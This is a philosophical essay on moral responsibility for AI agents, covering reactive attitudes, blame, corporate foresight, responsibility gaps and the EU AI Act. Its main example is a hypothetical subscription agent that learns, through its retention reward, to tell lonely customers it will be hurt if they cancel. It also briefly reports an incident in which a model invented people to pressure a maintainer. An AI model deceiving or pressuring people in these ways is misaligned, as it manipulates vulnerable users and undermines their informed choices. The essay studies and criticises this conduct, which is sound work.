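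They regard a weak AI as more like a coffee table than a mugger. Someone who bangs a knee on the table may reasonably be annoyed but can't sensibly blame it, and the same is true of a weak AI, even if it responds convincingly to people's rage.

This follows almost directly from their definition of weak AI, so it helps little with a system that has goals but no feelings. Their opening example, from Dan Brown's novel *Origin*, is more informative. An AI assistant called Winston arranges for its creator to be murdered on a live stream because that is the most effective way to publicise the creator's announcement. The intentional stance explains Winston's behaviour very well, but Smith and Vickers still don't count Winston as strong AI, because it lacks empathy and the attitudes that people have towards each other. If a system that plans a murder doesn't have a will in their sense, an agent with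 the goal of keeping customers certainly doesn't.

They also discuss companies, which raise a difficulty for the requirement about emotions. Deborah Tollefsen argues that people rightly blame tobacco companies, and not just their executives, for lying about cigarettes. She thinks a group can show ill will, and that it can respond to moral criticism because it can deliberate. Yet a company has no feelings apart from those of the people in it, so perhaps a responsible agent needs none of its own. Smith and Vickers could reply that a company contains people who can feel ashamed on its behalf and change what it does. This reply seems good, and it means that a language model agent is a less fitting target of blame than the company that runs it.

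Antill (2024), in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, argues that functionally sophisticated AI could be an appropriate object of reactive attitudes such as love without being conscious. Even if this is right about love, it doesn't follow for resentment, since parents love newborns whom it would be absurd to resent.

Smith and Vickers borrow a rule from octopus research to tell strong AI from a good imitation. Under this rule, one ascribes a human-like capacity only when nothing else can explain the behaviour. The agent's talk of being hurt fails this test because its training explains it. Nobody applies the rule to their neighbours, but it is fair to apply it to octopuses and language models because they don't share the judge's kind of brain or have a similar childhood, as neighbours do.

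Smith and Vickers disagree with Tollon about whether this leaves anything unaccounted for. They hold that if a system's makers couldn't have predicted its behaviour and weren't negligent, there is a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible for the harm. Tollon compares such cases to turbulence that tips one passenger's coffee over another. He thinks nobody is to blame, and that this isn't a problem for our practice of blaming people, though he grants that people may be left with anger that has no fitting target. The comparison is a poor fit for version A, because the company chose what to reward.

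### Dennett's further conditions

Dennett, who introduced the intentional stance, treated moral responsibility as a separate question, so its supporters can't cite him to show that an AI system is blameworthy. He remarked in 1971 that it is much easier to decide whether a machine is an intentional system than whether it is morally responsible. In "Mechanism and Responsibility" (1973), he distinguished the intentional stance from a personal stance, which presupposes the intentional stance and adds a moral commitment to the other as a person.

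In *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), Dennett asked how the notion of an intelligent, conscious, feeling agent is related to the moral notion of a person, an accountable agent with rights and responsibilities. He discussed six conditions for being a person:

1. It is rational.
2. Others can ascribe beliefs, desires and similar states to it.
3. Others take a certain stance towards it.
4. It can take that stance towards them in return.
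5. It can communicate in language.
6. It is conscious in some special way, which Dennett took to be a form of self-consciousness.

The first three conditions go together, and every intentional system meets them. The others are harder to meet. To reciprocate, a system needs beliefs and desires about the beliefs and desires of others. Dennett took his account of communication from Paul Grice, who held that a speaker who means something intends the hearer to recognise one of the speaker's intentions. He drew on Elizabeth Anscombe and Harry Frankfurt for his account of self-consciousness. A person can ask herself why she is doing something, argue with herself about it, and come to want desires other than the ones she has.

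If the tests support the ascribed goal, the agent in version A meets the first three conditions. It might meet the fourth if it changes its approach because of what it takes the customer to believe, as the bluffing poker player does. It produces sentences, but it is disputed whether language models have any intentions, including the kind Grice requires. Nothing in the case suggests that the agent has questioned its goal of keeping customers or could wish to be rid of that goal.

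Even an agent that met all six conditions might not count as a moral person. Dennett thought moral personhood is an ideal that people only approximate, so no list of conditions could be sufficient. He added that we doubt whether someone is a person when the question matters most. The clearer it is that they did something terrible, knowingly and freely, the more we wonder whether they are a person at all, and he thought nothing could settle the question.

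### Psychopaths

Among people, psychopaths most often prompt this doubt. Smith and Vickers exempt them because they lack empathy, but accept that others will be angry with them and probably punish them. According to Tollon, Shoemaker thinks this is only partly right. Resentment may be out of place towards someone who can't take his victim's point of view, but people still feel contempt for his character and expect him to give reasons for what he did.

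If a psychopath deserves contempt despite having no empathy, the agent's lack of empathy doesn't rule out contempt for it either. But contempt fits the psychopath because his conduct expresses what he values. He may have pursued his own advantage for years in many parts of his life, deceived people who trusted him and enjoyed it. The agent in version A lacks empathy and, as far as anyone can tell, also lacks such a history, the enjoyment and the values they would express. Contempt might begin to fit an agent that showed a comparably broad and stable pattern, but demanding an apology from it would still be pointless if it couldn't see what the apology was for.

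### An agent that apologises

Suppose the company gives the agent a memory that all its instances share. The customer rings back and says it was rotten of the agent to tell her it would be hurt. The agent apologises, cancels the subscription and refunds her money, and no instance says anything like that again. According to Strawson, someone who asks for forgiveness acknowledges that others might properly resent the attitude he showed, and repudiates that attitude for the future. The agent appears to have done both. If the customer can forgive the agent, it must have been something she could resent.

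Williams answers that current machines only "play-act" such exchanges. On Williams's view, participant attitudes such as resentment belong in relationships where both sides can reason with each other and contest and shape the norms between them, and machines lack the understanding, consistency and embodied experience to do this. The shared memory would provide much of the consistency, so Williams's reply has to rest on understanding and embodied experience.

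A tester can check whether the agent is able to contest anything. Suppose a second customer calls and accuses it of cruelty for charging a fee that is plainly stated in her contract. If the agent apologises as warmly as it did to the first customer, it is only placating people. If it politely tells her that she is wrong, and can explain why the first complaint was different, it is doing something very like quarrelling. The evidence would be stronger still if the agent objected to the company's own rule because it had understood the first complaint.

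Smith and Vickers would ask whether training fully explains the agent's apologies. At first it probably would, since developers can reward apologies that sound principled. But the more flexible the agent's behaviour becomes, the weaker this objection to blaming it is. Parents also train their children to apologise, and we don't conclude that every adult apology is a performance. If the agent handled new complaints well, for reasons that also governed the rest of its conduct, training would explain how it acquired the capacity to respond to complaints, rather than give us a reason to doubt that it has that capacity. Someone who thinks responsibility requires feeling could still refuse to blame the agent, but they would have to defend that requirement without pointing to any failure in its behaviour.

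Even then, it might not have been fitting to resent the original sentence. If a single complaint was enough to make the agent stop, it may not have understood what it was doing to a lonely person, and ignorance is an excuse. The apology would instead support treating the agent as responsible the next time.

### Desires that designers fixed

One argument for exempting the agent from resentment is that the company decided what the agent would want, so any will its conduct expresses is the company's. Smith and Vickers suggest that any ill will in a weak AI's actions may be the creator's, or may come from the human-made data behind the system.

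This argument only partly fits version A. The company chose the score, but nobody chose the sentence about being hurt or knew that training had made it more likely. The company wanted to keep customers, which is different from wanting to exploit the lonely ones, though it may have been careless about whether it exploited them.

Strawson's discussion of determinism gives a more general reason why the agent isn't exempt from resentment merely because training fixed its desires. He argued that people take the objective attitude towards someone because he can't take part in ordinary relationships, for instance because his picture of reality is pure fantasy, and not because they think his behaviour was determined. If every human act is determined in some sense, so are the acts of the people we resent.

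A defender of the argument can say that being designed is worse for responsibility than being determined, because someone else planned the result. Alfred Mele (2006) imagines a deterministic world in which a goddess, Diana, assembles a zygote so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will perform a certain act thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally, considers his reasons and performs the act. Many people feel that he isn't responsible, but it is hard to say how he differs from anyone else in that world. Some philosophers conclude that nobody in a deterministic world is responsible. Michael McKenna, answering a similar argument by Derk Pereboom, holds instead that someone with all the capacities of an ordinary adult is as responsible as an ordinary adult, whoever planned him.

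McKenna's reply seems better. If you learned that a goddess had planned your neighbour, you would be astonished, but he would still have known what he was doing when he lied to you. You might well blame the goddess too, but that wouldn't rule out blaming him.

Strawson's exemptions include a man whose mind someone has "systematically perverted". This plea applies to a person who existed before the interference and whose own values the act doesn't express. Training seems rather like such interference, and if the company started with a developer's model that used to be honest with callers, perhaps a similar plea could be made for the agent. Otherwise, there was no earlier agent for the training to corrupt.

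Watson's 1987 paper discusses a man shaped by a terrible upbringing rather than by a designer. Robert Harris murdered two sixteen-year-old boys in California in 1978 and then ate the rest of their hamburgers. He had been an affectionate child whose parents treated him brutally. People who learn this tend to feel sorry for the child and wonder what they would have become in his place, but they are still appalled by the man. His history complicates their blame but doesn't cancel it, because it doesn't show that he was unable to understand what he did. The agent in version A is a poor target for resentment because there is no sign that it could understand what it did, and it would be just as poor a target if nobody had designed it.

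## Whom to hold to account

Blaming the agent in version A could do some good even if resenting it makes no sense. Scolding sometimes changes how toddlers behave, for example, even though they can't deserve it. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that people have a pro tanto reason to blame AI systems, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. Their argument doesn't depend on whether any AI system is blameworthy.

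### What blaming the agent would achieve

Altehenger and Menges assume that blame does several useful things. They argue that if blame would still do enough of them when aimed at a new kind of target, people have some reason to aim it there. They count many reactions as blame, from open anger to calmly unfriending someone. They consider only systems that have something like beliefs and goals and act on them. An ascribed goal may be enough to bring a system within their argument, but they point out that toddlers and many animals meet the same conditions, and it remains an open question whether they are blameworthy.

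They reject the retributive idea that harming the guilty is good in itself, and they doubt that blame could harm a system that feels nothing. This doubt helps their case, because the usual objection to blaming the innocent is that blame hurts them.

Blame can also change behaviour, and they describe two ways it might change an AI system's. A human supervisor could review the blame the system receives and adjust its priorities, or the system could train on a large "blame database" and then learn from new blame by itself. They think AI systems might even respond to blame better than people do, since a well-programmed system wouldn't give in to temptation or retaliate against its accuser.

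In version A, ordinary correction would work better than either method. Customers who believed the agent mostly won't blame it, while others will blame it for charging a fee that their contract plainly states. An agent that learned to avoid blame might concentrate on the people least likely to complain, who could well include lonely customers. The company would do better to have someone review a sample of calls and penalise false claims about feelings, whether or not anyone objected. If a supervisor still has to decide which complaints are fair, a polite fault report would give her the same information as an angry one.

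Altehenger and Menges also say that blame starts conversations about what went wrong. They accept that current systems can't explain or justify their decisions well enough to take part, but note that people learn from discussing the crimes of long-dead slaveholders. Similarly, people could discuss a self-driving car that puts speed ahead of pedestrians' safety, but they could do so without blaming the car, by asking whether its priorities were acceptable and who set them.

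Protest is more promising. Following the philosophers Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert, Altehenger and Menges hold that a protest can serve a purpose even if the wrongdoer never hears it, because it puts on record that the victim deserved better. The ascribed goal helps identify what the customer is protesting, which is a system that will tell her anything to keep her paying, not just one odd sentence. But she can make this protest to the company, which can understand it and act on it.

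Blame also signals what the blamer stands for. Suppose the customer's sister hears the call on speakerphone and snaps, "What a rotten thing to say." While the customer is hesitating, this shows her that her sister is on her side. Retraining the agent next month or writing to the company wouldn't do that. Altehenger and Menges think cases like this can justify blaming a system even when a designer or a company is really at fault. That seems right, although the sister needn't believe that the agent deserves her anger.

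Their last function comes from Scanlon, who thinks that to blame someone is, roughly, to judge that he has damaged a relationship and to change one's attitude to him accordingly. They imagine an AI system that replaces a butler and starts hunting for bargains online when it should be planning the staff's work. The household stops relying on it and orders another. But people also stop relying on a thermometer that gives wrong readings, and nobody would call that blame. If blaming the agent involves no more than this, the company's engineers blame a faulty model whenever they replace it.

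So correcting the agent and complaining to the company would achieve most of what Altehenger and Menges want from blame. The main exception is an immediate response during the call. They accept that blaming a system may distract people from whoever is really at fault, but reply that the reason to blame it can be outweighed and that sometimes nobody else is blameworthy.

### Gogoshin's alternative

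Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, doubts that blame is worth extending, because it often works badly among people. Blame is supposed to encourage responsible behaviour and get wrongdoers to repair the harm they have done. But the philosopher Hanna Pickard has found that it can make recovery from addiction harder, and people who fear blame often hide their mistakes.

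Gogoshin takes an example from Bruce Waller, who describes how Toyota used to fire assembly-line workers for mistakes. Workers hid small faults until they became large ones, and the cars were notoriously bad. Toyota then began to treat reports of faults as useful and to look for causes throughout the production process, and its cars became known for their quality. Waller says air traffic controllers' error rate also fell sharply after a similar change.

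Gogoshin proposes that people take control of an AI system before it is used. Everyone with a legitimate stake should have to endorse its deployment, knowing what it does, how often it goes wrong and how badly. Their consent should depend on how necessary the system is and whether it serves the public interest. They would then share responsibility for the system and treat its mistakes as opportunities to improve it. Gogoshin doesn't specify who the legitimate stakeholders are or what counts as necessary.

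This procedure might well have stopped version A before the first call. Customers presumably have a stake in how the company handles cancellations, and they seem unlikely to endorse an agent that the company rewards for preventing cancellations. An ascribed goal would help them decide, because they could use it to predict what the agent would do in situations that nobody has tested.

The proposal is less convincing once the customer has lost her money. Toyota wanted to build good cars, and its workers' fear kept it from finding out about defects. The subscription company profits from the defect, so it may not fix it even after finding out. Gogoshin could reply that a regulator can order refunds without blaming anyone. But how much the company should pay, and whether it should also be fined, may depend on how careful it was, and that is much of what people mean by asking whether it was to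 blame. The no-blame approach seems better suited to the company's staff. An engineer who notices the sentence in a transcript should be able to report it without risking her job.

### Experiments on blaming machines

Psychologists have studied whether people blame machines and whether this changes how much they blame other people. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 participants a story about a person, a group or a robot that knowingly risked causing serious harm. The outcome was either bad or neutral. Participants made similar judgements about all three agents when asked how wrong the act was and how much blame the agent deserved. They could say that the robot "knew" about the risk only in a metaphorical sense, but they were unwilling to do so. They blamed the robot less when harm resulted than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggested that people may sense the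 danger of letting the responsible humans escape blame.

In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), the same researchers told 347 participants about an AI system that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser, and varied how sophisticated the system was. The more sophisticated it was, the more readily participants said it knew about the risk, and the more they blamed it. The results also suggested that they blamed its human user less.

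*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on bail decisions with 200 participants each. Participants blamed AI systems and people to a similar degree for the same task, but they assigned people more of the forward-looking kinds of responsibility, such as obligations. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima and other colleagues, 2021) reports two studies with 3,559 participants in total. Participants wanted to punish automated agents, although they didn't attribute mental states to the agents or think the punishment would achieve deterrence or retribution.

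In *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) asked 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore how much credit or blame someone deserved for producing something beneficial or harmful. The person had used an ordinary language model, a model personalised on their own earlier writing, or no AI. Participants generally gave users of the personalised model more credit for good results, but the type of model made no significant difference to blame for harmful results, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed people more if they had used either type of language model than if they had used none. Using AI therefore doesn't always reduce the blame people receive, and may increase it.

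Two 2025 studies examined how people judge the systems themselves. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak and colleagues had 975 participants rate 26 entities. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. But they were more willing to hold AI systems responsible than to credit them with feeling, and rated a self-driving Tesla about as responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. Many people, then, don't seem to share Véliz's view that responsibility requires feeling. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis described immoral behaviour by a chatbot or a human assistant to 720 participants, who then thought worse of other chatbots or human assistants too. In a second experiment with 684 participants, the offender had a name, and the effect persisted only for AI. If people react to version A in the same way, some of the blame will fall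 on honest phone agents at other companies.

All of this is much stronger evidence about whom people blame than about who deserves blame. In Stuart and Kneer's stories, the robot is described as knowingly taking a risk, so participants who blame it may just be accepting that description. But in version A, it is disputed whether the agent knows it is taking a risk.

There is also no fixed amount of blame to share out. If two people steal a piano together, each can be fully to blame. Likewise, even if the agent were blameworthy, this alone wouldn't make the company less so. However, someone who relies on a sophisticated system may have better reason to trust it than someone who relies on a crude one, which could partly justify the shift that Kneer and Stuart found. This doesn't help the company in version A, because the cleverer an agent is at keeping customers, the more reason the company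 has to check how it does so.

### What the company could foresee

The goal ascribed to an AI system bears most clearly on whether people are to blame for what the system does. Blame for an outcome depends partly on whether a person foresaw it or should have, and an ascribed goal helps to predict what the system will do. An engineer who expected an agent to mislead people isn't excused by her belief that it has no mind. The common law long took a similar approach to dogs. An owner who knew that his dog tended to bite was liable if it bit someone, and the court didn't have to decide what the dog was thinking.

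The American Model Penal Code has useful terms for different degrees of foresight. Someone is negligent if he should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and reckless if he was aware of it and ignored it. He acts knowingly if he is practically certain of the result, and purposely if he wants it. In version A, the company could pass through several of these mental states while the agent's behaviour stayed the same.

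Before testing the agent, the company has chosen to reward conversations that end with the customer still subscribed. It doesn't know about the sentence, and nobody there wants to exploit lonely people. But it has rewarded an outcome without penalising dishonest ways of reaching it, and the danger of doing so is well known. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025) warn that AI systems may learn deceptive techniques simply because these improve their performance. A few hundred simulated calls would probably have revealed the problem, so the company was at least negligent if it ran none. If it ran sensible tests and the agent behaved well in all of them, the company has a much better excuse.

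Setting a goal for an AI agent could also be worse than negligent. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that paid participants according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could delegate the task by setting a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, more than 84% chose a setting that involved some cheating. Setting a goal apparently lets people get dishonest results without asking for them. A manager who rewards retention and avoids asking how the agent achieves it may be doing the same thing, and his ignorance would not excuse him, because he chose it.

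Suppose the company now has the results of the tests described earlier. With the reflex explanation included, the probability that the agent has the goal of preventing cancellations was about 64%. The company should think it more likely than this that the agent will press lonely customers, because an agent with only trained reflexes would press them too. The company can therefore foresee the harm without knowing which explanation is right.

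It can also estimate how many people the agent will mislead. Suppose 500 lonely customers ring to cancel each month, the agent tells 60% of them that it will be hurt, and a quarter of those stay who would otherwise have left. That is

500 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 75 people a month.

It hardly matters that the company can't say which 75 people they will be. A brewery that sells a batch of beer knowing it will poison about 75 drinkers can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know their names. If the company now leaves the agent on the phones, it is reckless and arguably acts knowingly.

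The difference between a goal and a reflex does matter when the company chooses a remedy. Deleting sentences about being hurt may be enough to fix a reflex. But an agent with the goal would probably find another false appeal, so the company would need to change what it rewards or take the agent off cancellations.

Once the customer has told the company what happened to her, it should refund her money and find out who else stayed after hearing the same sentence, since most of them won't know they have anything to complain about. If the company keeps the agent as it is because the agent brings in money, its position is close to that of the clerk in version B. Like him, it knows that the sentence works on lonely people and uses it for that reason. A complaint also changes version C. The company may have had an excuse while everyone had forgotten the recording, but it no longer has one after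 someone has pointed the recording out.

This account of culpability seems to reward ignorance, since a company that never tests its agent never becomes reckless. The obvious answer is that companies have a duty to test, and that deliberate ignorance is no excuse. It would also help to treat a company that reports a bad result more leniently than one that conceals it, and Gogoshin's examples give some reason to think that this works.

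More than one company may be involved. For example, one firm may have developed the underlying model and another trained it to retain subscribers. If the first knows that its model tends to exploit badly chosen rewards, it should warn its clients. The second chose the reward and gave the agent access to the notes on the customer's account. Within each firm, blame depends on what each person knew and could change. A manager who read the test results and approved the agent anyway is more to blame than the engineer who reported them.

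The UK AISI incident shows how quickly ignorance can stop being an excuse. It may have been hard to foresee that an agent would invent people to pressure a maintainer. But replays have since shown that Mythos 5 tends to attack again in the same situation. Anyone who now gives the model a similar exercise with open internet access and its filters off should expect behavior of this kind.

### The responsibility gap

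Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does. He held that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. A learning machine acquires its rules from experience, so its makers and operators may be unable to predict or control what it does. It would then be unfair to hold them responsible, and the machine can't be responsible either. Robert Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about autonomous weapons.

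The company in version A might say that this describes its position, since nobody wrote the sentence or knew that training had made it more likely. But people are often responsible for harm they foresaw only in general terms. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is responsible even if they don't know which child will pick it up. The company could have foreseen that an agent rewarded for retention would say misleading things to some customers.

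An ascribed goal counts against a responsibility gap. Matthias's argument applies only to systems whose behaviour people can't predict, and a goal is worth ascribing only if it makes the behaviour easier to predict. If the company says that the agent was obviously trying to keep the customer, it can't also claim that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. It can still say that it learned about the goal only afterwards, which would be an excuse if it had tested the agent properly beforehand.

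Some philosophers reply to Matthias that "responsibility" covers several things. According to Gogoshin, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. This distinction helps in version A, where the company can owe the public an explanation of how its agent works even if no employee is culpable for the call. Daniel Tigard concludes that our practices are flexible enough to leave no gap. Peter Königs accepts that gaps may exist but doesn't find them very worrying, partly because sanctions can be justified by their future benefits.

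John Danaher is more worried, because he thinks people will want someone to punish for harm done by machines and may lose trust in the law if nobody deserves punishment. Kneer and Christen (2024) examined this in *Responsibility gaps and retributive dispositions*, using a story about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants in the United States, Japan and Germany were quite willing to hold the weapon responsible, and partly excused the people involved. So one danger is that people will satisfy their wish to punish by blaming the machine when somebody else deserves the blame.

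Another reply is that people can take responsibility for things that weren't their fault. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that a senior enough person could agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous military robot does. Maximilian Kiener proposes that those who develop and use an AI system can take on a duty to explain the harm it causes, apologise, check on the people affected and take precautions against it happening again. The subscription company could appoint a senior person to take on this responsibility before it launches the agent.

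Waller objects that nobody can become blameworthy by volunteering. This is true, but it isn't a strong objection to Kiener's proposal, under which a volunteer gives the customer an explanation and an apology without claiming that anyone was at fault. The proposal can't help where there is nobody to volunteer, as with the agent that keeps phoning people after its company has dissolved. If everyone took reasonable care, that case may involve a real responsibility gap.

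People may also deserve blame for a system's bad results without deserving as much credit for its good ones. *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023) argues for this asymmetry in how people should assign responsibility for what language models produce. One reason to expect it is that credit usually requires skill or effort, whereas carelessness is enough for blame. Suppose the agent happens to say something kind that helps a customer through a bad evening. The company deserves little credit, because nobody there wrote the words or tried to produce anything like them. Nobody there wrote the sentence about being hurt either, but the company is still to blame for not checking.

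The asymmetry between praise and blame also applies outside AI. Drivers aren't praised for avoiding pedestrians, though they can be blamed for hitting them. The asymmetry has limits, since a company that works hard to make its agent honest deserves some credit when the agent tells a customer the truth and loses a sale. Still, it explains why the fact that nobody at the company chose the agent's words is a better reason to withhold praise than to withhold blame.

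### Manipulative techniques in the EU AI Act

European law has had to decide whether a ban on manipulation by AI should depend on anyone's intentions. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, prohibits companies from selling or using certain manipulative systems. As the European Commission sets out the rule, all of the following must be true:

1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
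2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide as they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. In July 2026, the European Union amended Article 5 to also ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These additions apply from 2 December 2026, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) explains. The amendment leaves the wording of Article 5(1)(a) unchanged.

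The wording seems unclear on whether intention is required, since "purposefully" suggests that it is, but "or the effect" suggests that the effect alone is enough. When the law was still a draft, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023) proposed judging purpose entirely by behaviour, using Carroll and colleagues' definition of intent. Under that proposal, an ascribed goal could be enough to make a technique purposefully manipulative.

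The Commission's reading comes close to this. The Commission says that the provider's or deployer's intent to distort behaviour is "a sufficient, but not a necessary, condition", and that the ban covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. It counts techniques as purposefully manipulative if they are designed to, or "objectively aim" to, influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. It also says that the objective of distorting behaviour may belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself. The law still holds companies responsible, not their systems, so a goal ascribed to an agent can help make its owner liable.

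The goal could matter to a court because the Commission excludes manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided that the company has taken appropriate precautions. If the agent in version A had talked of being hurt once in several hundred calls, for no particular reason, the company could plausibly call the sentence incidental. It can't do so if tests show that the agent says such things mainly to customers who are about to leave. But a court might not need to consider the goal, because the Commission treats deceptive techniques as a separate category, which covers false or misleading information that has the effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour.

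In judging whether significant harm was reasonably likely, the Commission considers it particularly relevant whether the provider or deployer could have foreseen the harm and what they did to prevent it. A company that had seen the test results and kept using the agent for phone calls would be in a much weaker position than one whose careful tests had found nothing.

The Commission's reading could be wrong. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A court could take "purposefully" to require a human purpose, at least for manipulative techniques. However, the 2026 amendment gives the Commission some support. Under the new bans, a deployer's use of a system is illegal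 only if it is "for the purpose of" producing the forbidden material. The legislators could evidently require a purpose explicitly when they wanted to, and they included no such condition in Article 5(1)(a).

Whoever wins that argument, the ban probably doesn't cover version A, because six months' fees are unlikely to count as significant harm. The Commission considers how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But it also says the effects on each individual must be material and significant, so small losses to thousands of customers may not add up to a violation. It wants the bans in Article 5 interpreted narrowly, since breaking them can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic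 situation, but loneliness by itself isn't obviously any of these.

The customer may do better under ordinary consumer law, which still applies to AI systems. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive sales practices. According to the Commission, an authority needs to show only that such a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision, not that it changed anyone's behaviour. The company could argue that an average consumer, whom the law presumes to be reasonably observant, would ignore a phone line that claims to have feelings. The company's own records would be the best evidence against this, since training made the sentence more common because customers who heard it tended to stay.
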